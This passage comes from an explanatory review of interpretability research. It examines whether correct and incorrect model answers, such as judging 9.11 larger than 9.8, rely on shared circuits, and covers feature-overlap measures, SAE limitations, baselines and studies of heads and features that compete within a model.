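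The surviving result would not establish that correct and incorrect runs use the same components. Even if a separate circuit in later layers produces the error, transplanting attention outputs at layer 10 could repair it by preventing that circuit from starting.

A replication should first settle which prompts to use, align their tokens by meaning, and test attention patterns and attention outputs separately. It should then test hundreds of number pairs, in both orders and several wordings, and base its sample size on the number of pairs instead of repeated runs. It should also check the software versions. Sandoval lists version 4.35.0 of the Transformers library, but according to a reply on Hugging Face, which hosts the model, Llama 3.1 needs features introduced in version 4.43.0.

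The replication should report the logit difference as well as the final answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses both kinds of measure, checking whether a patch makes the right option the model's top choice and how far it moves that option's logit relative to the others. The answers 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9.", so the researcher would have to append "9." to the prompt and compare the logits of "8" and "11" as the next token.

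A donor prompt with different numbers would help show what the transplant carries. If copying from a simple-format question about 5.7 and 5.25 still made the model answer 9.8, the transplant would be changing how the model handles the format. If the repair worked only with 9.8 and 9.11 in the donor, the transplant might be copying information about those numbers or their comparison.

One could test the claim about even heads by comparing them with random sets of 16 heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this general kind. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Twenty random sets would be enough for a basic test, because if parity made no difference, the even heads would have only a 1 in 21 chance of improving the logit difference more than all 20.

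## How is feature overlap measured, and how much is a lot?

Feature counts need controls, just as transplants do. Sandoval found that the correct and incorrect runs shared 16 of their top 20 features at layer 10 but only 2 at layer 7. Neither number means much unless we know how many features the two prompts would share anyway. The measured overlap also depends on the formula used, how many top features are compared and the SAE.

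### Four formulas

Sandoval's measure, shared features divided by the length of the list, works when both lists have the same length, as they do here. When one run has more active features than the other, the result depends on which list one divides by. The Jaccard index avoids the problem by dividing by the number of different features on the two lists combined:

Jaccard = features on both lists ÷ features on at least one list

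For two lists of length k that share s features, this is s ÷ (2k − s). The decimal study's figures convert as follows.

| Layers | Shared features | Shared ÷ 20 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 13 | 8 | 40% | 0.25 |
| 14 and 25 | 12 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 10 and 31 | 16 | 80% | 0.67 |

Sandoval's summary of 40% to 60% overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.25 to 0.43. The two measures are easy to confuse when comparing studies. For two lists of 20 features, a Jaccard index of 0.6 means 15 shared features, while an overlap of 60% means 12.

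Both measures ignore how strongly the features are active. The weighted Jaccard index takes each feature's coefficients in the two runs, a and b, and divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

weighted Jaccard = Σ min(a, b) ÷ Σ max(a, b)

Cosine similarity instead treats each run's coefficients as a vector and measures the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = Σ ab ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

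It equals 1 when the coefficients in one run are an exact multiple of those in the other.

The table applies these formulas to the two shared features that Sandoval found amplified in the incorrect run. It compares them with the two made-up features from the first section, one tracking numerical size and the other the number of digits.

| Coefficients in the incorrect run | Coefficients in the correct run | Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard | Cosine |
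|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 and 4.6 (Sandoval) | 9.8 and 2.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.9998 |
| 5 and 8 (made up) | 5 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The weighted Jaccard index is almost the same in both rows, but the features changed in different ways. In the made-up case, one feature overtook the other, which reversed the answer. In Sandoval's case, both features grew by nearly the same factor, so the larger one was 78% of the total in the correct run and 77% in the incorrect run.

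Growth like this need not affect the answer. Each layer of Llama rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so if every feature grew by half, the next layer would receive almost the same input. The growth matters if these two features grew relative to the others. Sandoval thinks they did, since he describes format features overriding numerical ones, but he does not give the numerical features' coefficients in the two runs.

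### How many features do unrelated prompts share?

Two random lists of 20 from 32,768 features would share 20 × 20 ÷ 32,768 features on average, or about 0.01. By that standard, even the two shared features at layer 7 are far more than chance would produce. But the standard is much too low, because some features are active far more often than others. If feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of all tokens, two unrelated tokens will share on average

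p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

features, assuming that the features active on one token tell us nothing about those active on the other. Suppose an SAE activates 50 features per token. If all 32,768 were equally common, two unrelated tokens would share 0.08 of them. If 40 were active on half of all tokens and the others divided the remaining activity equally, two unrelated tokens would share about 10.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of features that are active more than 90% of the time. Some are also orders of magnitude stronger on the marker that opens a text than on ordinary tokens. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if both runs open with the same marker, its features will be identical in both. This could affect Sandoval's count if he combined features from all tokens in a prompt.

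Sun and Stolfo (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many common features track real properties, such as a token's position or part of speech, so it would be a mistake to discard common features as noise. But they help little in telling two runs apart, so it would make sense to report overlap both with and without them.

Real sentences provide a better baseline. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active at the end of 300 sentences with those active at the end of paraphrases, translations and unrelated sentences. The main model was Google's Gemma-3-27B, with SAEs that activated 10 to 20 features at a time. The last column below shows how many features two lists of 20 would share at each Jaccard index.

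| Sentences compared | Average Jaccard across layers | Equivalent out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 | 16.9 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 15.5 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 | 13.3 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 11.2 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 4.6 |

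Sandoval's 16 shared features at layer 10 are consistent with shared components, but a prompt and an ordinary paraphrase of it share about as many. The 12 shared features at layers 14 and 25 are closer to the overlap between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase.

The two prompts share two features at layer 7, fewer than an English sentence shares with an unrelated Russian one. That is strange, because the prompts contain the same question in nearly the same words. The format may have had an unusually strong effect at that layer, or Sandoval may have compared tokens that do not correspond.

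These comparisons are rough because the models and SAEs differ. But Karne found the same general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with the *Llama Scope* SAEs, which makes it less likely that the results are specific to Gemma.

Even when feature overlap is high, most of it can be baseline overlap, which also appears between inputs that don't share a meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined rare features in TopK SAEs. When one of these features was active on a sentence, it was also active on a paraphrase of that sentence 69% of the time and on a paraphrase of a different sentence 45% of the time. About two thirds of the overlap would therefore have occurred without any shared meaning.

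### The comparisons that are missing

The two runs in the decimal study differ in format as well as in correctness, and a change of format affects many features even when the request stays the same. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect with 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models. They made small changes to the prompts' punctuation or wording, and larger ones such as adding irrelevant context or putting the request in a different format. For features that responded in a consistent direction, they measured the size of the change.

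In all 27 SAEs, the changes of context and format had a stronger effect than the small edits. The effects also repeated on new versions of the prompts, where the selected features changed in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for randomly chosen features from the same candidate pool. Researchers can therefore measure how a format normally changes the features and allow for this when studying an error.

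Four comparisons would help to interpret Sandoval's count. He had already tested suitable prompts for the first three.

| Comparison | Example | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct runs in different formats | 8.7 and 8.12, in the simple and Q&A formats | The effect of the format when the answer stays right |
| Two incorrect runs in different formats | 9.8 and 9.11, in the Q&A and chat formats | Whether the errors share features that correct runs lack |
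| A correct and an incorrect run in the same format | 8.7 and 8.12 against 9.8 and 9.11, both in the Q&A format | The difference that remains when the format is fixed |
| Unrelated prompts | The decimal question and a history question, both ending in the same token | The overlap to expect without a shared task |

Suppose the two correct runs also shared 16 of 20 features at layer 10. The four differences between the correct and incorrect runs would be no more than the format normally produces, so we could learn nothing specific about the error from the count. If the two correct runs shared 19, the extra differences would be worth investigating by changing those features and seeing whether the answer improves.

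Comparing runs in the same format removes the main confound but introduces a smaller one, because the runs use different numbers. One would need many pairs of numbers to separate features that go with errors from features that merely respond to particular digits. Comparing two incorrect runs is the most direct way to look for a separate error circuit. If the same few features appeared whenever the model was wrong, in any format, and never when it was right, they would be good candidates for such a circuit, even if overall overlap was high.

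### Twenty features out of fifty

The top-20 lists leave out more than half of the roughly 50 features active in each run. If each run had exactly 50 active features and the top-20 lists shared 16, the full lists could share anywhere from 16 to 50, or 32% to 100%.

The range is even wider at layer 7, where the two top-20 lists contain 38 different features between them. All 38 could be active in both runs, if the 18 missing from each list ranked below its top 20. The full lists could therefore share anything from 2 features to all 50, even though this layer looks like the study's clearest evidence of separation.

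Because of the cut-off, a tiny change in a coefficient can also push a feature off one of the lists, though it would barely affect the weighted Jaccard index over all active features.

A short list of features can still be useful if it includes the ones that most affect the output. Mei and Ma tested this with a simple classifier that reads a prompt's SAE features and judges whether the prompt is safe. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose up to 20 features with large, consistent responses to a change in the prompt. These accounted for 56.2% of the total effect on the classifier's score. Choosing features by their effect on the score captured more than 90%. The classifier is separate from the process the model uses to answer, but a list chosen by activation could also omit much of what determines the model's answer.

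### How the SAE changes the count

An SAE can also make two runs look more or less similar than they are. One cause is splitting, in which several features divide up what the model may treat as a single piece of information. Shi and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, where one SAE spread a property of the names' positions over at least ten features, even though the property has only two possible values. Most of those features were active on different prompts. If an SAE split a number-comparison feature by format, two runs could compare numbers the same way without sharing any feature for it.

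Absorption has a similar effect. An SAE feature that responds to a general property may be inactive where a more specific feature represents that property instead. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S was inactive on "short" because a feature for that particular word carried the information. The general feature is then missing from the list even though the information is still present.

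Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often SAEs miss features in a tiny artificial model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features with a closely matching direction stayed inactive when they should have been active. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 such features did. So closely matching directions do not guarantee that an SAE's list of active features is complete.

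Merging can instead make overlap look higher than it is. An SAE with too few features may combine two properties that often occur together, such as numbers and questions about numbers. The merged feature could then appear in both runs even if the model represented only one property in the first run and only the other in the second.

#### Different training runs

Training an SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values, produces two different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such SAEs, each with 131,000 features, for one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared. TopK SAEs, the kind that *Llama Scope* is based on, varied more between runs than an older design.

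How much SAEs disagree depends on how one matches their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and matched features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead matched features by when they were active, in the small model Pythia-70M. By that measure, 68% of one SAE's features had no match in another, although many features are rarely active, which inflates this figure.

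Sandoval used the same SAE for both runs at each layer, so these differences don't directly reduce his overlap, but they mean another SAE might have given a different count. This is especially concerning for a study of formats, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features often respond to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The "Q:" and "A:" in the prompts are such details.

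The unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. Comparing those regions may therefore be more reliable than counting individual features. Repeating the count with a second SAE would be a simpler check. *Llama Scope* provides SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features for every layer.

#### What the features leave out

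An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, so two runs can share every listed feature and still differ in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Sandoval acknowledges this and puts the reconstruction error at 0.86%, which would be very small. That figure matches a mean squared error of 0.0086 that *Llama Scope* reports for long texts, but a mean squared error depends on the scale of the activations and can't simply be read as a percentage.

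The missing part is usually larger in other models. Shi and colleagues cite a study of Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share of the variation in activations fell as the SAE grew, but appeared to level off at 18.6%. They also report that a circuit built from SAE features worked much worse when researchers removed the unreconstructed part of the residual stream, so some of the computation must depend on information that feature counts leave out.

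Using base-model SAEs on the chat model could also introduce error. *Llama Scope* tested them on about 4,000 conversations and found that they transferred well, except at layer 31. At layer 15, for example, replacing activations with the larger SAE's reconstructions increased the prediction error by 0.090 in the chat model and 0.162 in the base model.

That suggests the SAEs still work well on average, but it doesn't show that each feature still means the same thing. The chat format's special markers are also probably rare in the web pages, books and code used to train the SAEs. If Sandoval's incorrect run used the chat format, some of the missing overlap could come from the SAEs handling unfamiliar tokens badly.

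#### Would random directions give the same result?

High overlap might not depend on meaningful features. If two activation vectors are nearly the same, they will have similar coefficients along almost any set of directions, including random ones, so their top-20 lists will overlap.

This is a realistic concern, because other measures of SAE quality have failed similar tests. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained with their directions fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, when a language model used written descriptions of features to predict when they would be active. Repeating the overlap count with random directions would show whether the learned features add anything. Researchers should also report the cosine similarity of the original activation vectors, which requires no SAE.

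### Shared components and shared function

A more basic problem, which even a perfect SAE would not solve, is that two circuits can share many components and do different things, or share few and still be able to do each other's tasks. Structural overlap is the proportion of components or connections that two circuits have in common, while functional overlap is how well one circuit can do the other's task.

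Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, measured both. They studied ten tasks in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they used attribution to score every connection in the model and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They measured the structural overlap between two tasks as the Jaccard index of their circuits' connections.

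For functional overlap, they used faithfulness, a measure of how much of a model's performance a circuit preserves. Suppose the task is to calculate 2 × 12 + 3. They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from a corrupted prompt, such as 13 − 4 + 9. The faithfulness of the circuit is

(score with the circuit − score on the corrupted prompt) ÷ (score on the original prompt − score on the corrupted prompt)

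where the score is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the whole difference between the two prompts, and 0 means that it preserves none of it. The circuit can come from the same task or from a different one. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Which term to calculate first | Singular or plural verb |
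|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Which term to calculate first | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

The circuit for sums in words did almost as well on sums in digits as that task's own circuit, 0.52 against 0.58. These two circuits also had relatively high structural overlap. The circuit for choosing a verb preserved much less of the model's performance on sums. (Its score of 1.60 on its own task means that the right verb had a bigger lead than in the full model, presumably because some of the replaced signals had favoured the wrong one.)

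Functional overlap can be greater in one direction than the other, which the Jaccard index can't show. The circuit for sums in digits scored 0.43 at identifying which term to calculate first, but the circuit for identifying that term scored only 0.29 on sums in digits.

Functional overlap also needs a baseline, such as the scores of random circuits of the same size. The verb circuit scored 0.40 at identifying the first term, nearly 80% of the score of that task's own circuit. Verb agreement and the order of arithmetic operations are unlikely to share that much machinery. More likely, the test was too easy, since it scored only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers in another model, Qwen3-8B, the verb circuit did worse on this task.

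The Jaccard indices were low for most pairs of tasks, while faithfulness varied much more. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may carry out a large part of the computation in several tasks. If so, counting every connection equally would understate how much the circuits have in common, so low structural overlap does not prove that two tasks use independent mechanisms.

High structural overlap can be just as misleading. In an extreme case from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a John-and-Mary circuit had at least 90% of the known components but a faithfulness of zero. On a second task, completing a date range with a later year, a circuit with at least 90% of the known components had a faithfulness of only 51%.

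SAE features raise the same issue, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". Removing certain features from a plural noun made the model choose a singular verb, but other features active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Counting active features would weight both kinds equally.

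Calculating the weighted Jaccard index from each feature's estimated effect on the answer, instead of its coefficient, would be an improvement. Features that push towards opposite answers in the two runs should count as different, so one would have to compare positive and negative effects separately. The result would still be an estimate and would still omit connections.

A functional test of the decimal error would start by using many pairs of numbers to find a circuit that reproduces the right answers in the simple format. One would then run that circuit on the prompts that fail in the Q&A format, replacing the rest of the model's signals. If it also gave the model's wrong answers, that would be good evidence that the same circuit produces both right and wrong answers. If it gave the right answers, the errors would depend on something outside the circuit, even if the two runs shared 16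 of their top 20 features. Most of GPT-2 small's errors on the John-and-Mary task seemed to depend on something outside the standard circuit.

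## How can the same active components give opposite answers?

Two runs can share every active feature and still give opposite answers, because the answer depends on the sign of a weighted sum. The terms can have different values in each run, so their sum can be positive in one and negative in the other.

### A sum with two terms

Take the made-up pair of features from the first section again, but with different weights: +1.0 for the value feature, which compares the sizes of the numbers, and −0.8 for the length feature, which treats the longer decimal as the larger number. The lead of the right answer, 9.8, is then

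lead = 1.0 × value activation − 0.8 × length activation

| Run | Value activation | Length activation | Lead of 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 3 | 2 | 3.0 − 1.6 = +1.4 |
| Incorrect run | 2 | 3 | 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 |
| Incorrect run, length feature scaled by 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 − 1.92 = +0.08 |
| Incorrect run, length feature removed | 2 | 0 | +2.0 |

Feature overlap between the correct and incorrect runs is 100%. The model gets the question wrong whenever the length feature is more than 1.25 times as active as the value feature, so the answer depends on the ratio between them.

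Removing the length feature gives the right answer a much larger lead than scaling it does, but the model may need that feature for other tasks. In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.8. Suppose a question about which version is newer produces activations of 1 and 3. The lead of 9.8 is −1.4, so the model correctly answers 9.11. Without the length feature, the lead would be +1.0 and the model would wrongly answer 9.8. With the feature scaled by 0.8, the lead is −0.92 and the model still answers 9.11. But if the version question produced activations of 2 and 3, as the decimal question did, no fixed change to these two features could make the model answer both questions correctly.

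The example also shows why a feature's strength means little without its weight. Sandoval did not measure the weights of the features he found amplified in the incorrect run.

### What the sum leaves out

Real models do more than add up a fixed set of terms. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to trace how features affect one another, which required simplifying the model so that the effects add up. For each prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale each layer's input. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the feature becomes active only if the sum passes a threshold. This works for one prompt at a time, and the frozen parts can also change between a correct and an incorrect run.

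Because features have thresholds, a small difference in input strength can change which features are active. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and receives an input of 1.1 in one run and 0.9 in the other, it is active only in the first. Two runs could therefore share all their features at one layer and only some at the next, even if the model has no separate circuit for errors.

The same active features can lead to opposite answers when different attention heads carry their information. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced both answers back to broadly similar features on the word "banana", carried by different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits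 and activates features for plausible statements, while another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and activates features for false statements.

A head's attention is calculated by multiplying features at one token with features at another, so the effect of a "banana" feature depends on which colour it is paired with. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model classify 18 + 5 = 23 as true and 18 + 6 = 23 as false. Since the model was right each time, these cases show that routing can reverse an answer, but not that it causes errors.

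A component that lowers the right answer's logit on one task may also be useful in general. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, and it improves the model's predictions overall.

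In the John-and-Mary task, however, the right answer is a name that has already appeared. The head lowers that name's logit, so anyone who studied only this task would probably call the head faulty. Its contribution also depends on other heads. When the researchers ablated the heads that copy the name, this head and a similar one had less to suppress, and the change in their outputs accounted for 39% of the model's compensation. Removing a component therefore also changes what other components contribute.

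### Reliable and unreliable components

In their parentheses study, Rai and colleagues looked for competing contributions in seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama2-7b, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each prompt ended in an unfinished line of code, such as `print(str(str(819`, which the model had to close. The models' tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so each of the four sub-tasks has a one-token answer. Every model was at least 99% accurate when the line needed one or two parentheses. When it needed four, accuracy was 0% for the GPT-2 models, 1% for Llama2-7b, 83% for Pythia-6.9b and 87% for CodeLlama-7b.

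To score a head or neuron, the researchers converted its output at the last token into logits. They counted it as correct if the right token scored at least as high as the other three closing tokens. They treated a component as part of a sound mechanism if it was at least 70% accurate on more than one sub-task. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 reached 70% accuracy on one sub-task, six on two and one on all four.

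That one was head 0 in layer 30, the head that outperformed the whole model. It attends mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison probably gives the head a slight advantage, since it ranked only four tokens while the model chose from its whole vocabulary. But it suggests that the model sometimes failed even though one of its heads favoured the right token.

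Most components were less selective. Rai and colleagues counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit at least half as large as the highest it gave any token. Some components promoted the right token nearly every time it was needed, but none promoted it only when it was needed. They call this "noisy promotion" because a component raises the right answer and some wrong ones together, and the model's answer depends on the components' combined effect.

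One example is neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b, the neuron described earlier whose multiplier changes sign. Its fixed vector gives high scores to both three and four closing parentheses, so when the line needs four, the neuron also boosts three.

An SAE feature could not change direction like this, because its coefficient is never negative. An SAE would need a separate feature for each direction, so it could show a difference between two runs that a count of active neurons would not show.

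### Turning up the reliable heads

The repair method, RASteer, ranks components by the number of sub-tasks they handle well and breaks ties by F1 score, which combines how often a component promotes the right token with how rarely it promotes that token at the wrong time. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a fixed factor. It boosts the same heads for all four sub-tasks, since nobody would know in advance how many parentheses a line needs.

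Boosting ten heads was enough to repair GPT-2 XL. On lines that needed three parentheses, boosting five heads was enough, whereas boosting 60 neurons did nothing. With 60 boosted heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on the four-parenthesis one.

Unlike a transplant from a correct run, this repair uses only what is already in the failing run. Doubling an output of zero would leave it at zero, so at least some of the sound heads must have been active when the model failed. If the contributions simply add up, the factor must exceed the ratio of the harmful contributions to the helpful ones. In the decimal example that ratio is 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2, so multiplying the value feature by more than 1.2 would correct the answer.

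We would expect this if components compete within a run. The unreliable components also don't look like a separate error circuit, because many of them are accurate on another sub-task. For example, a head that adds noise when the line needs four parentheses may help when the line needs one.

The method did little harm to the models' general coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, boosting 20 heads led CodeLlama-7b to solve about one fewer problem and Pythia-6.9b about one more. Llama2-7b solved nine more, raising its score from 11.58% to 17.07%. Boosting up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

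Rai and colleagues also boosted 30 heads on arithmetic problems with two numbers. The gains were much less even:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

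The largest gain was 20.25 percentage points, for multiplication in Pythia-6.9b. GPT-2 XL still failed every addition problem. It may have no heads that promote the right sum, which would leave nothing useful to boost, but the experiment does not establish that.

The failure of GPT-2 Small on four parentheses is harder to explain. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each had one head that was accurate on this sub-task, and their best heads had similar F1 scores. Yet the method worked on GPT-2 Medium, and the researchers found no reason for the difference.

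Boosting heads that matter for a task can even lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten well-chosen heads raised accuracy to about 100%. When Rai and colleagues also boosted five heads that activation patching had identified as important at earlier tokens, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads supply information to later ones, so boosting them probably disrupts what the later heads receive. Adding up the heads' direct contributions does not capture this effect. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive picture may miss other interactions, such as suppression, and that their synthetic prompts may have exaggerated the method's success.

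### Removing the heads that favour the error

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) removed heads to test whether some cause errors. They studied problems that models solve step by step, with more steps than the models were likely to have seen in training. The errors were concentrated at a few kinds of token. In a parity puzzle with 50 actions, for example, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

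The researchers compared correct and incorrect predictions at these tokens. Six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing the answer were the same in both groups. In the incorrect predictions, two of these heads carried information about both the wrong token, which ranked 2.47 on average in their outputs, and the right token, which ranked 4.33.

Li and colleagues set each head's output to zero and measured how much the probability of the model's original prediction fell. Earlier in the model, a few basic heads were essential to both right and wrong predictions. The other heads that mattered most for right predictions were almost entirely different from those that mattered most for wrong ones.

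Removing a single head could often correct the answer. In the incorrect cases, removing any one of four heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. In new samples from two tasks, removing individual heads corrected errors and largely preserved answers that were already right. Of the 15 heads that mattered most to the corrected predictions, 14 were also in the top 15 for ordinary correct predictions.

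This is stronger evidence of harmful competition than the parentheses study provides. It also comes closer to showing a separate error circuit, because removing the harmful heads did little damage to correct runs. But those heads may still be active in correct runs, since the researchers ranked heads by their effect on the prediction, not by whether they were active. The harmful heads also influence the answer through later heads that correct runs use. Correct and incorrect runs can therefore appear to share components or not, depending on which layers one examines and whether one measures activity or effect.

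The researchers built an automatic repair system in which a small classifier chooses heads to remove when the model is uncertain about its next token. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%, or to 61.3% when the system was given the exact error locations. Even with those locations, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct stayed at 0% on multiplying long numbers, so removing the chosen heads does not fix every error.

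### When a familiar name prevents "I don't know"

A shared feature can also cause an error by suppressing another feature that would have prevented it. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question and lead the model to decline. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress these "can't answer" features.

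When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and declined to answer. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active for both Jordan and Karpathy, though more weakly for Karpathy.

To see why even weak recognition could be enough, suppose the "can't answer" activation is 2 minus the strength of recognition, with a minimum of zero.

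| Question | Strength of recognition | "Can't answer" activation | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 2 | Declined |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 5 | 0 | Answered correctly |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 2.5 | 0 | Named a paper by other people |

The strengths are invented, but the researchers tested the direction of the effect. Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for Karpathy increased the "can't answer" activation and eventually made the model decline to answer. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made the model sound unsure of an answer it could otherwise give correctly, so removing these features would not fix the errors without causing new problems.

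These tests leave part of the mechanism unexplained. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and changes to the features' activations generally had to be large compared with their normal levels.

A count of shared active features could miss this error. The "can't answer" features are silent or weak in both the Jordan and the Karpathy run, so comparing the two would not reveal that these features should have been active in the Karpathy run. Ameisen and colleagues point out that lists of active features leave out suppressed ones, and that the researchers found these by comparing familiar names with unfamiliar ones. A better comparison for the Karpathy error would be a run in which the model correctly declined to name a paper, as it did for the less well-known researcher Josh Batson.

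Other models can recognise a name without having reliable facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier could already distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But that version often invented details when answering questions about familiar names. Reliability improved steeply with model size, up to 11 billion parameters.

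Errors that draw on real knowledge of a subject also seem harder to prevent by training. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model to decline questions that it would otherwise answer with a falsehood unrelated to what it had learned about the subject. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions where its false answer drew on what it had learned. Training it on this second kind raised the 28% to only 33%.

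However, fame does not always make errors more likely. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One version of Claude erred in 17.40% of those cases and 34.19% of the others. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as between a person and a field or an award. The familiarity of Karpathy's name explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered at all, and his association with deep learning may explain which paper it chose.

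## When a model fails on a reworded problem, is it still using the same circuit?

Arithmetic is a good way to test whether a model changes circuits when it makes an error, because writing a sum differently doesn't change its answer. Two studies from 2026 took this approach and seem to disagree. Naganna and colleagues concluded that Llama models use one set of neurons for equations, stories and code, and fail when those neurons are in the wrong state. De Varda and colleagues studied 13 models and found that the circuit for sums in digits shared few units with the circuits for sums in words. Models that barely used the digit circuit almost always got the answer wrong.

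### One set of neurons for equations, stories and code

Naganna and colleagues started from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which traced basic arithmetic in language models to a small set of MLP neurons that follow simple rules of thumb. Each neuron responds to a numerical pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 44 + 22, one neuron might raise the scores of answers in the sixties and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 6. Together they give 66 the highest score.

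To see whether the same neurons do this in every format, Naganna and colleagues tested the base versions of three Llama models on the four basic operations, with answers from 0 to 999. Accuracy on multiplication shows how much the format matters:

| Model | Equations | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

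Llama-3-8B got 621 of 2,520 products wrong when they were written as equations, but only 78 when they were written as code. So it got at least 543 products right as code but wrong as equations.

For each of the three formats, the researchers used attribution to shortlist MLP neurons at the final token and patching to rank them. They then compared the lists of top neurons in each layer across formats. The lists were most similar when they held about 50 to 100 of the 14,336 neurons per layer. Longer lists included more neurons that mattered in only one format.

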